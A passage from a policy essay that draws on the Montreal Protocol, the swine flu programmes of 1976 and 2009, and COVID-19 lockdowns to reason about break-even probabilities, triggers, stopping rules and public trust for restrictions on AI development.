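For the treaty, EPA's $3,575 billion is e × H, the harm prevented if the science was right. Dividing $21 billion by that gives 0.6%, so on these figures, a person who gave Rowland and Molina's theory only a 1% chance of being right would still have favoured the treaty.

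The test becomes harder to pass with each further step. Going from a freeze to the full treaty added $261 billion in benefits and $14 billion in costs, so that step had a break-even probability of about 5%. The additional American cuts added about $14 billion in benefits and $3 billion in costs, which raised the break-even probability to roughly 21%. A government that quotes only the figure for the whole package may hide how much more the last step costs relative to its benefits.

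Disagreement about e can matter as much as disagreement about the danger. In the earlier example, Ruth and Martin were judging a $20 billion restriction meant to prevent a $100 billion disaster. Ruth thought the restriction had a 90% chance of working, so her break-even probability is about 22%. Martin thought it had a 10% chance, so his is 200%. Since a probability can't exceed 100%, Martin should oppose the restriction even if he is certain that the danger is real.

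But anyone can make p* as low as they like by choosing a large enough H. If the harm in the first example were a million instead of a thousand, the restriction would be justified at a probability of about one in 8,000, and so would many others, including bad ones. EPA avoided this problem by building H from cases of disease that doctors already knew how to count. There is no agreed H for the most extreme AI dangers, such as human extinction, and a defender of a pause who relies on an enormous one should expect critics to say that the same reasoning would justify anything. C is also easy to understate, because it has to include the benefits that the restriction prevents or delays, such as a new medicine.

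### What delay does to the benefit

The CFC controls imposed costs at once, but most of the cancers they prevented would have occurred decades later. Economists compare amounts at different dates by discounting, which means dividing a future amount by (1 + r) for each year of waiting, where r is the annual discount rate. A benefit of 1,000 that arrives in 30 years is worth about 412 today at 3% and about 131 at 7%.

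The discount rate has a large effect on the break-even probability. If the harm of 1,000 in the first example would occur in 30 years and the cost of 100 falls now, p* rises from 12.5% to about 30% at a rate of 3%. At 7% it rises to about 95%, so the government would have to be almost certain of the danger to justify acting. Discounting matters much less when the danger is near, since a harm of 1,000 three years away is worth 816 today at 7%.

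EPA tested how much its result depended on assumptions such as the growth of CFC use, the value of a life, other countries' participation and progress in medicine. The discount rate mattered most. At 2%, benefits were about 170 times the costs. At 6%, the benefits from avoided cancer deaths alone were about 12 times the costs, so the break-even probability would be around 8% instead of 0.6%. The treaty's benefits far exceeded its costs at both rates, but for a restriction with a smaller margin, the choice of rate might determine whether benefits exceed costs.

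Economists disagree about the right discount rate. One argument for a high rate is that money people don't spend today can grow, and that future generations will probably be richer and better able to pay for their own protection. The argument for a low rate is that a fatal cancer in 2070 is as bad for the person who has it as one today. Sunstein, drawing on the economist Stephen DeCanio, says that EPA's low rate can be read as some altruism towards future generations, though only of Americans. Defenders of a restriction with distant benefits should publish the result at several rates, as EPA did, because opponents will otherwise recalculate it at other rates themselves.

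### Modelling the world without the treaty

EPA made its forecast before the treaty took effect. Atmospheric scientists have since revisited the question with better models in "world avoided" studies. The best known, *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009), proceeds in steps, each using the result of the one before.

The chain begins with emissions. Newman and colleagues assumed that without regulation, production of ozone-depleting chemicals would have grown by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years. CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere, and some last for a century or more, so they reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine atoms.

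The third link is ozone. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, gives it up to a loose oxygen atom, and can then start again, so one chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. The loss is fastest over Antarctica, where very cold air forms clouds whose particles speed up the reactions. Newman and colleagues used a model that computed chemistry, temperature and winds together, which matters because ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight. Losing ozone makes the air colder, which can make further loss easier. In their simulation of a world without the treaty, the world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. In the 2050s, the same kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic hole made ozone collapse in the lower stratosphere over the tropics.

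The fourth link is ultraviolet light at the ground. With so little ozone left, the radiation that causes sunburn more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes. At some shorter wavelengths, which ozone now blocks almost completely, radiation increased by a factor of up to 10,000.

The last step, estimating disease, requires records of how skin cancer and cataract rates vary with exposure. According to Kiowa County Press, researchers from the National Center for Atmospheric Research, the consultancy ICF and EPA estimated that the treaty and its later amendments will have prevented about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 63 million cataracts in the United States by the end of this century. These estimates are much larger than EPA's in 1988, partly because governments later strengthened the treaty from a 50% cut in CFCs to a complete phase-out.

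Scientists can check the middle of the chain by running the same model with actual emissions and comparing the result with measured ozone. The two ends are weaker. At the far end, people would have covered up against the much stronger sunlight, which would have prevented some of the cancers but been a burden in itself. *It's official*, a post on a geology blog, also points out that Newman and colleagues did not include the effect of the extra CFCs, which are strong greenhouse gases, on sea surface temperature.

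The most doubtful assumption is that nobody would have cut emissions between the mid-1970s and 2065. American consumers and regulators had already cut back in the 1970s, and Sunstein notes that many countries reduced their emissions earlier and further than the treaty required. Some government would surely have acted before ozone collapsed over the tropics. The simulation is therefore better understood as showing the harm from never acting, and the treaty's benefit as the harm avoided by acting years earlier, which is smaller but still very large. Scattered national action might not have achieved much, however, since EPA estimated that the United States acting alone would leave ozone loss in 2100 almost unchanged. Predicting what people would have done without a policy is even harder in an epidemic, because they change their behaviour within days of hearing a forecast.

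### Recovery, and the need to keep measuring

People can also see the treaty's benefits as the ozone layer recovers. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole. The 2022 United Nations assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continue. UN scientists have published the executive summary of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

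Those dates could slip. Governments banned ozone-depleting chemicals for uses that release them into the air, but factories may still use them as feedstock, the raw material for other products. Reimann et al. (2026) found that about 3.6% of the feedstock produced escapes, compared with 0.5% in the reference projection. If nothing changes, the leaks could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

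The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to whether the treaty is working, because it also depends on the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since the early 1990s, and its maximum ozone shortage was more than 25% below the 1990 to 2010 average, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the hole with NASA, attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, the lead author of the 2009 study, estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the chemicals had still been at their peak. This is a small benefit in one year, but the estimate is easier to defend than a forecast for 2065 because the weather and the chemical levels were both on record.

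Such comparisons depend on instruments that need funding. In September 2026 the WMO warned that the ability to track long-term ozone recovery was disappearing (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). Monitoring is easy to cut when a danger is receding, but without it the treaty's defenders would lose their best evidence.

### Why the case was easy to hold

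The ozone treaty had advantages that few precautionary restrictions share. The harm was measurable, because scientists could map the hole and watch it grow to the size of the United States. The harm was also easy to picture. Sunstein thinks skin cancer and the idea of losing a "protective shield" moved the public as a more abstract danger would not have.

Chemists could also measure the cause. They could track the level of CFCs in the air, predict how much ozone a given amount would destroy, and check whether the level fell once production stopped. This kind of evidence might persuade someone like Martin.

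Substitutes existed or were being developed, so most people gave up very little. Families that stopped buying one kind of aerosol spray bought another. Sunstein reports that new technology brought the cost of the controls below the $21 billion the EPA had expected.

Finally, the producers changed sides. DuPont supported an international freeze in 1986, after progress with substitutes, and later pledged to phase out production. Sunstein is unsure why, but CFCs were not very profitable, the company's reputation was at stake, and American firms expected to do well in a market for replacements. Imperial Chemical Industries, the British producer whose interests had shaped the United Kingdom's opposition, changed its position for similar commercial reasons. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it did and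 had been naive about the politics.

Producers that support a restriction can also profit from it. Limiting the supply of CFCs would raise their price, and EPA expected this to transfer between $1.9 billion and $7.3 billion from consumers to other parts of the economy by 2000. If the government simply gave quotas to existing producers, they would receive that money and have a reason to delay the substitutes. EPA suggested a fee to remove this incentive. A compute cap that reserved scarce permits for today's largest AI developers would create the same problem.

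Poorer countries needed persuading as well. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90% of the CFCs. The treaty gave developing countries ten more years to phase them out, and wealthier countries provided an initial $400 million to help. Countries that did not comply faced trade sanctions.

An AI restriction would start with fewer of these advantages. Regulators can count chips and measure computing power, but they have no tested way to estimate how much a given amount of computing adds to the risk of catastrophe, and no visible evidence comparable to the ozone hole. A weaker or better-tested system may be an adequate substitute for some uses, but a developer whose business is building the most capable system has no obvious replacement to sell.

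### The claim that the danger was exaggerated

Despite this record, the treaty was still subject to the preparedness paradox. In 2022 the American conservative commentator Matt Walsh remarked on Twitter that people had been told for years to panic about the hole in the ozone layer and then stopped hearing about it, implying that the danger had never been serious. Many people replied that the subject had faded from the news because governments had banned the chemicals and the ban had worked.

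That reply is right about the cause but overstates the recovery. The hole still opens every southern spring, and in 2026 it was larger than in most years since monitoring began. People stopped hearing about it because the decline in the chemicals had turned an emergency into a slow recovery, which is less newsworthy.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, made a more serious criticism in *EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk*. It accused EPA of grossly overstating the danger of ozone loss and the benefits of its ozone rules, which the agency had valued at between $8 trillion and $32 trillion. It argued that nobody had measured the predicted long-term rise in ultraviolet light, and that no clear evidence linked ozone loss to the growing number of skin cancers.

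The absence of a rise in ultraviolet light cannot settle the question, because the controls were supposed to prevent one. As with the tiger repellent, EPA's defenders cannot count it as proof of success either. They must rely on the chemistry and on measurements from Antarctica, where large ozone losses did occur. The critics have a stronger case against the dollar estimates. The trillions of dollars in estimated benefits depend on decades of projected CFC growth, the dollar value placed on a life and a low discount rate, and a reasonable person could choose slower growth, a lower value or a higher rate.

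The decision is hard to attack because the estimated benefits exceeded the costs by so much. On the 1988 figures, the treaty would still have been worth its cost if EPA had overstated the benefits a hundredfold. At a 6% discount rate, there was room for about a twelvefold error. Critics would have to find errors larger than that to show that the treaty was a mistake, and not just that EPA's estimate was too high.

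## Set the conditions for stopping: the flu scares of 1976 and 2009

The case for the ozone treaty could withstand large errors, but most precautionary decisions have a smaller margin. A government that acts on weak evidence also has to decide what would make it stop. In 1976 the United States set out to vaccinate its whole population against a flu pandemic that never came, and officials had not decided what would change their minds. Joseph Califano, who became health secretary the following year, asked Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a doctor who taught public health, to study the programme. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs the decisions from official files and interviews.

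### From Fort Dix to the White House

In January 1976, respiratory illness spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey. One sick recruit refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, reported swine flu in samples from him and three others. Scientists linked this kind of virus to the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. The recruits also seemed to have caught it from each other, not from pigs. Blood tests later suggested the virus had infected up to 500 of them, though doctors confirmed only 13 cases. By March, investigators had looked for the same spread in nearby towns, at other camps and abroad, and found none.

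The CDC's advisory committee met on 10 March. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, but they did not argue over these numbers. They agreed that manufacturers should make a vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked at what point the government would stop preparing to immunise everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. A *New York Times* reporter who was there recalled that nobody answered him.

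David Sencer, the director of the CDC, then wrote a memo to his superiors describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and a choice of "go or no go". They had about two weeks to decide. Manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised eggs, and Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, explain that once the roosters went to slaughter as usual, production could not restart for several months. The memo recommended buying vaccine for everyone, at an estimated cost of $134 million. After hearing Sencer's case, the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". His letter presented widespread swine flu as certain, though five days earlier most of the experts had put the odds at one in five or less.

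President Ford could not easily refuse. One participant in the White House discussions called the memo "a gun to our head", because it would leak if he rejected its advice. On 24 March Ford asked a room of scientists for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He asked for objections and heard none, though one expert later regretted not telling him to hold off on injections until the threat was real. Ford went straight to the press room with Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the polio vaccines, and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child".

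### Forty million injections and no pandemic

The programme soon stalled because insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits. In July Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether anything had changed since March. Months had passed without a new case, and most specialists thought a pandemic was becoming less likely every week. Cooper told him that one was still possible and its probability still unknown. This was accurate but didn't help Ford, because, as Neustadt and Fineberg put it, "there can be no fall-off from 'unknown'", and he carried on with the programme. In August an unexplained illness, later called Legionnaires' disease, killed people who had attended a veterans' convention in Pennsylvania. Laboratory tests soon ruled out flu, but the scare had given the stalled legislation new momentum, and within days Congress made the federal government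 liable for claims over the vaccine.

Vaccination began on 1 October. On 11 October three people over 70 with heart conditions died shortly after being vaccinated at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended the programme. Investigators found no link to the vaccine. With so many old people getting injections, some were bound to die soon afterwards by coincidence. CDC staff had expected this but had not prepared the states or the press. Most states soon resumed. By mid-December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. In that time, doctors had found one new case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

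In November, a doctor in Minnesota reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and sometimes death. Other states soon reported more cases. According to early figures, vaccinated people were about 11 times as likely as others to develop it. Their risk of developing it was about 1 in 105,000, and their risk of dying from it was about 1 in two million. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would mean about 380 cases and 20 deaths. Officials could not describe the risk on the consent form until they had measured it, so they suspended the programme on 16 December. Mass vaccination never resumed.

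Sencer and Millar, who had both worked on the programme, put its cost at $137 million. Newspapers reported $1.9 billion, the total for the spending bill that included it, and the error persisted. By February 1977 people had filed 104 damage claims worth almost $11 million, and Califano had decided to replace Sencer. CDC also lost some standing. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that it had been almost the last federal agency journalists generally regarded as above suspicion.

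### Three decisions taken as one

Neustadt and Fineberg chiefly criticise Sencer for presenting three separate steps, making the vaccine, storing it and injecting it, as a single choice. Only manufacture had to start within two weeks. The government could have stored the vaccine and begun injections only after a second outbreak of a stated size, which they call "a trigger everyone could understand". They also fault officials for not writing down the plan's assumptions, such as that one dose would be enough for a child, or that no new liability law would be needed. Both assumptions turned out to be false. Without a written list to check, Ford had no basis in July for reconsidering his March decision.

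Vaccinating everyone was still defensible by the break-even test. The 1968 flu pandemic killed about 34,000 Americans, according to *Heading Off the Next Pandemic*. Suppose a similar one was coming and the programme would have prevented half of the deaths, or 17,000. At the value EPA later placed on a life in its ozone study, and allowing for inflation, $137 million is equivalent to about 85 deaths. Vaccinating all 216 million Americans would have caused about 110 more through Guillain-Barré syndrome. The break-even probability is then 195 / 17,000, or a little over 1%, which is lower than the odds most of the advisers had in mind. (This ignores people who were paralysed but survived, and also the illness that the vaccine would have prevented.)

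But this calculation compares vaccinating everyone with doing nothing. Alexander suggested making the vaccine and waiting to use it, which would have avoided every vaccine injury if the pandemic never came. CDC staff had rejected waiting because the vaccine took two weeks to work and air travel could spread the virus faster than clinics could respond. Some critics replied that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months.

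Whether two months was fast enough depended on how quickly the virus spread. Suppose the trigger was an outbreak of 100 people, and each infected person passed the virus to 1.3 others every three days. Eight weeks later, a new round of infections would number about 13,000, and most people would still get their injections in time. If each person infected two others, that round would be about 40 million, ignoring immunity. Nobody in March 1976 knew which rate was closer to the truth, though the virus's failure to spread beyond Fort Dix was some evidence for the lower one.

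The months of waiting would also have been informative. Nobody outside the trials received the vaccine before October, so vaccination could not explain the lack of cases until then, which was evidence against the danger itself. Sencer and Millar caution against trusting a quiet summer too much, because the 1918 virus also caused an early outbreak at an Army camp and then did not spread widely until late summer. They maintain that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. That is a good argument for making the vaccine in March, but a weaker one for still injecting it in December.

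### The 2009 pandemic and the charge of exaggeration

In 2009 a new H1N1 flu virus did spread around the world. In May, Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic* that officials had to decide what to do while the threat was still modest. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 June, which brought some governments' contracts with vaccine makers into effect. Governments bought large amounts of vaccine and drew on stockpiles of antiviral drugs. France ordered 94 million doses for about 65 million people, fewer than one in ten of whom took the vaccine.

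The 2009 pandemic was milder than planners had feared. WHO had counted about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths when it announced in August 2010 that the pandemic was over, and researchers later estimated the true toll at about 150,000 to 575,000. Unlike in 1976, the danger materialised, and the dispute was over whether the response had been out of proportion to it.

In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2010), which brings together members of national parliaments, voted that the handling of the pandemic had wasted large sums of public money and caused unjustified fear. It found "grave shortcomings" in how openly officials had made decisions and said that WHO had "vastly overrated" the seriousness of the disease. Paul Flynn, the British MP who wrote the report behind the vote, called it "a pandemic that never really was" (PharmaTimes, *Pharma slammed over "the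 pandemic that never was"*).

Critics also accused WHO of changing its definition of a pandemic just before the outbreak by removing the reference to severe disease. WHO denied this, according to IP-Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination in WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010). Two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, whose article is quoted in Inside Story, blamed rigid adherence to plans written in advance rather than a conspiracy with drug companies. They said that the virus fitted the new definition but not the old one. Whether or not WHO changed the definition, the test in 2009 was spread. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* likewise explains that the extent of spread, not the lethality of the virus, determines whether there is a pandemic. A mild virus could therefore trigger plans that governments had written with 1918 in mind.

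WHO appointed an outside committee to review its conduct, chaired by Fineberg, the co-author of the 1976 study. The committee's preliminary findings defended WHO against the charge of overstating the threat, according to CIDRAP News' *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response* (2011), and cleared it of malfeasance, according to IP-Watch's *Committee Nears Final Review of WHO Performance on H1N1 Pandemic* (2011). The committee's final report, WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), criticised WHO for lacking a consistent measure of severity and for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret. It also concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic, which is close to the opposite of what the parliamentarians had feared. Sceptics had some reason to discount the verdict because WHO had commissioned the review, but they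 too had complained about the secrecy that the committee criticised.

### Do false alarms weaken later warnings?

A government that acts whenever the chance of a pandemic is between 2% and 20% should expect between four and 49 false alarms for every real one. If each false alarm makes people less willing to listen, the policy could defeat itself. Neustadt and Fineberg expected that for some years people would accuse CDC of crying wolf when it proposed new preventive measures. But flu scares are too rare to show whether this happens, so the best evidence comes from tornado warnings. About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and the proportion varies from place to place.

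*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used that variation to study American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. It compared casualties in areas with more and fewer false alarms, accounting for factors such as the tornado's strength and how much notice people had. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between areas, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher. False alarms mattered about as much as the length of notice. This suggested that the National Weather Service could not save lives by issuing warnings more readily, because the extra false alarms would cancel out the gain.

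The study did not observe whether people ignored the warnings, so other differences between the areas could explain part of the result. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed 804 residents of 17 counties, within a month of a tornado or a warning, about what they had done. Only about one in nine of the households contacted took part. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, but they did not know that they had more false alarms. About 65% of all respondents rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although in most places more than half of the warnings were false. It is hard to see how false alarms that people have not noticed could make them complacent.

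*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the actual share of false alarms in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to act. Lim and colleagues conclude that fears of complacency "may be overblown". However, about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, and a study of such places might miss complacency that sets in well before that point. Trainor and colleagues review earlier research on hurricanes and floods, which also mostly found no effect.

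Together, the tornado studies suggest that false alarms may make later warnings somewhat less effective, but they do not show that people stop listening. The comparison with policy is loose. A tornado warning takes perhaps half an hour of a family's time in the basement, while the 1976 programme injured people, and an AI restriction could cause some people to lose their jobs. Tornadoes also strike often enough that people remember why the warnings exist. The flu record is not reassuring. American officials in 2009 had studied the lessons of 1976 carefully, but Gerwin (2012), in *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic*, still found a gap between the government's messages about the new vaccine and what the public believed about its safety.

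People may also forgive some false alarms more easily than others. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% of respondents described a reasonable warning that did not come true, and 35% described one that nobody should have issued. A government can influence which kind people think they have seen. Ford and Cooper could have said in March 1976 that a pandemic was unlikely but would be terrible, and that they were buying vaccine in case it came. When nothing happened, the public would have had less reason to feel misled. Likewise, critics who already call some AI warnings false alarms would have a weaker case against a forecaster who gave disaster a 10% probability than against one who predicted it.

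### Triggers, review dates, stopping rules and end dates

A trigger is an event, named in advance, that starts or tightens a restriction. Most of the burden comes only if the event happens, and everyone can then see why the government is acting. Legionnaires' disease showed how quickly a visible danger can get a legislature to act, even when it turns out not to be the danger people feared. For AI, a government could pass a compute cap that takes effect only when a system first shows a specified ability in an official test, such as copying itself to other computers without permission. The trigger has to measure the right thing, which WHO's did not if the aim was to identify severe disease. It also has to come early enough, so a trigger is useless if the first clear sign of danger would be the catastrophe itself. If developers run the tests, they have a reason not to find the ability.

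A review date commits officials to reconsider a restriction that is already in force. This guards against inertia, which is strong once a leader has taken a public position. Sencer and Millar themselves list among their lessons that a presidential initiative is harder to modify or stop. Ford's meeting in July 1976 was a review of a kind, but it changed nothing because Cooper was checking only whether a pandemic was still possible. A useful review needs a written record of the original assumptions, with probabilities where possible, and people who did not make the first decision. Califano held one in February 1977, when ordinary flu broke out in Florida and the only vaccine against it was mixed with the swine flu vaccine. He put outsiders on the panel and let the press and television watch. The panel advised releasing the mixture for people at high risk, and he agreed the next day. Newspapers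 that had attacked the original programme praised the decision. Reviews also have a drawback, since each one gives the companies under restriction another chance to lobby.

Alexander's question called for a stopping rule, which states what evidence would end the restriction. Such a rule lets a government retreat without appearing to admit a blunder, and it gives critics something definite to hold the government to. The restriction must not itself produce the evidence. The lack of flu cases in the summer of 1976 met this condition, but a lack of accidents during a pause in AI development would not. A better rule for a pause would depend on the results of safety tests on existing systems, or on a method of control that independent researchers had tried and failed to defeat. Officials should also decide beforehand how much harm from the restriction they will accept. In 1976 they built a system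 to look for side effects but did not decide what to do if it found one. However, the people who write a stopping rule cannot foresee everything that will matter, and a strict rule could force them to lift a restriction just as a new danger appeared.

An automatic end date, often called a sunset clause, makes a restriction lapse unless the legislature renews it. Lawmakers who doubt the danger may accept a two-year cap when they would reject a permanent one, and if the warning was a false alarm, the restriction ends without anyone having to admit a mistake. The weakness is that it also lapses if the danger remains. If the restriction has worked, the renewal vote will come after two calm years, when the preparedness paradox is at its strongest. Companies can also wait out a short limit by building data centres and preparing larger training runs for the day it expires. Requiring a public review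 before the vote would help if the review applied the stopping rule and did not simply count accidents. The length of the term should depend on how soon useful evidence is likely to arrive. One or two winters might be enough for a new flu virus, but AI has no comparable season to wait for.

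## Keep support while people bear the costs: COVID-19

Review dates and stopping rules only help if people put up with a restriction for long enough to reach them. In 1976 the US government asked Americans to have one injection against swine flu. In 2020 governments asked people to close their businesses, keep their children at home and stay away from dying relatives, and many asked again the following winter. The harm from COVID-19 was visible, with over seven million deaths counted worldwide by 2024, so people had better evidence of the danger than they are likely to have for AI. But governments still relied on models to estimate the benefit of the restrictions, and they had to defend those estimates to people who felt the hardship every day.

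### Planning for deaths instead of preventing them

Epidemiologists had warned of a pandemic for decades. In *Why Were We Not Prepared?*, the journalist Gardner (2020) recalls that the 2003 outbreak of SARS, another coronavirus, persuaded the club that runs Wimbledon to add pandemics to its insurance. Few governments or companies were as careful. Gardner points out that ignoring a danger with a 1% annual chance of striking saves money in nearly every year, so the people who ignore it usually look sensible. After a disaster, people spend freely on preparation, but as memories fade, they let insurance lapse and stockpiles expire.

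When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, British officials told him that a flu pandemic had a 3% chance of arriving in any year and could kill 750,000 people in a reasonable worst case. At that rate, a minister who serves three years has about a 9% chance of facing a pandemic, but the chance that one arrives within 25 years is more than 50%.

In 2019, many people thought the United Kingdom was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, notes that the only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011. Its planners assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die, which meant up to 837,500 deaths in the 2020 population. They aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. They doubted that anyone could slow the virus much, and they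 did not discuss suppression, which means cutting contact so sharply that the epidemic shrinks. In 2019, the official worst case for a new disease other than flu was 200 deaths.

Hancock told the Inquiry that this was "a strategy for dealing with the disastrous effect of a pandemic" and not for preventing one. He thought that was a bigger mistake than preparing for flu instead of a coronavirus. His account is convincing, given the documents, but he had been responsible for the strategy for about 18 months when the virus appeared.

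Officials had also been warned that they were unprepared. According to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*, a 2016 rehearsal, Exercise Cygnus, concluded that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic, and the Inquiry found that nobody learned from it. Northern Ireland's health department recorded a similar warning in its risk register but did too little about it. The Inquiry heard that the department lacked the resources to do more.

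The strategy relied on voluntary cooperation and stopped far short of a lockdown, a legal order to stay at home. Ministers therefore had to decide on a lockdown, write the rules and win consent for them within days. Hallett accepts that a lockdown should be a last resort, but says governments should decide in advance when one might become necessary and be open about the legal powers they would use. The same applies to a pause in AI development, because people are more likely to accept one if they have already heard what would lead to it and what it would involve.

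### The curve chart and the missing exit

Restaurants, theatres and places of worship closed, and children missed months of school. Hallett reports that loneliness, mental illness and exposure to violence surged. Matt Fowler, who lost his father to COVID-19, told the Inquiry that only ten people could attend the funeral, while more than 300 stood along the route. The benefit to each person was a somewhat lower chance of catching or passing on the virus.

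Governments used a chart to explain why people should accept restrictions. *The coronavirus response* (Pawson, 2020) describes the standard version: a tall curve of cases without protective measures, a lower and later curve with them, and a line marking how many patients hospitals could treat. The chart was persuasive because it showed people what could happen without the measures before anyone knew the outcome. Pawson, who studies how social programmes work, objects that both curves were hypothetical. Modellers drew the second by changing the assumptions behind the first, and they had to guess how people would behave.

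The Imperial College team's projections of March 2020, which included half a million British deaths if nobody did anything, depended heavily on such guesses. The team assumed that 30% of hospital patients would need critical care, but in early records from 166 British hospitals the share was 17%. The team also assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others at the start. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) later estimated 2.8 for England in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. After five rounds of infection, one case leads to about 80 new ones at 2.4 and 172 at 2.8. So the team overstated one part of the danger and understated another, and a critic who mentioned only the first error would have given a misleading picture.

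The chart's more serious fault was that it showed a single hump with an end. That suited the British government's first approach of slowing the epidemic so that hospitals could keep up, while accepting that a similar number of people would eventually catch the virus. But under suppression, most people never catch the virus, so it can spread again as soon as they return to normal, and the restrictions have no natural end until a vaccine arrives. Knock and colleagues estimated that even by December 2020, the share of people who had been infected ranged from about 8% in the South West of England to 22% in London.

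The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says that none of the four UK governments entered the first lockdown with a plan for leaving it, and none gave enough attention to a possible second wave. In England, ministers lifted most restrictions on 4 July 2020, limited gatherings to six people in September, introduced local tiers of rules in October and imposed a second lockdown in November. People who had accepted the first lockdown as a way to flatten one curve had good reason to feel that they were now being asked for something different. A pause in AI development could cause the same reaction if a government presented it as a short delay and then kept extending it. The government should tell the public at the start what the pause is meant to achieve, and what will happen if that isn't done in time.

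In Germany, Christian Drosten's public warnings about the preparedness paradox probably alerted some people to it, but the warnings were not evidence that the measures were working.

### Trust, fairness and officials who broke the rules

The Inquiry found that the "Stay At Home" campaign was effective at maximising compliance in the first lockdown. The short message may have discouraged people who needed medical treatment from leaving home, but its meaning was clear. Later rules differed between the four nations and sometimes between neighbouring areas, and people could not tell advice from law. The Inquiry concluded that the confusion undermined trust and compliance, and at times made the rules practically impossible for the police to enforce.

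Knock and colleagues estimated that each infected person in England infected 0.68 others on average in mid-April, during the first lockdown, and 0.88 in mid-November, during the second. At November's level of contact, the figure would have been 1.05 without the immunity people had gained in the first wave, and the epidemic would have kept growing. Contact may have been higher than in April because people were weary of complying or because the rules were looser, with schools and some workplaces open. The estimates cannot separate these two causes.

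Countries also differed in how much force they used. Pawson contrasts England and Wales, where police were supposed to engage, explain and encourage before enforcing the rules, with France, where people had to carry a form stating why they were outdoors. French police carried out about 19 million checks in eight weeks, more than one for every four residents. Fines started at €38, soon rose to €135, and reached €1,500 for repeat offenders. A compute cap would need fewer inspectors because it would apply to a few companies with very large data centres. A deployment limit on a product used by millions of people would depend much more on their willingness to comply.

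Officials who broke their own rules did some of the clearest damage to public confidence. In May 2020, newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had driven his family from London to Durham during the lockdown. Researchers at University College London, who were surveying tens of thousands of people at the time, found that confidence in the government fell sharply in England over the following days. They found no comparable fall in Scotland or Wales, where people were rating their own governments. All three nations were living through the same epidemic, so the story is the most likely cause of the fall in England. The Inquiry also found that allegations of rule-breaking by ministers and advisers caused great distress and undermined public confidence.

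Nothing about the virus or the value of staying at home had changed that week. This is what we would expect from Vivien Schmidt's account of legitimacy, in which unfair conduct can cast doubt on a policy whatever its merits. The equivalent for AI might be a government laboratory training a system above the legal cap, or an exemption for a favoured company. There might be good reasons for a military exemption, but ministers would have to explain them before someone else revealed the exemption.

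Fairness also depends on who bears the burden. COVID-19 was more likely to kill people who were old, disabled or from certain ethnic minorities, and the restrictions also harmed vulnerable and disadvantaged groups. The Inquiry found that governments could have foreseen the harm from restrictions but did not adequately consider it. It did not measure how much unfairness reduced compliance, so the evidence for that effect is weaker than in the Cummings episode.

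### Three million deaths averted

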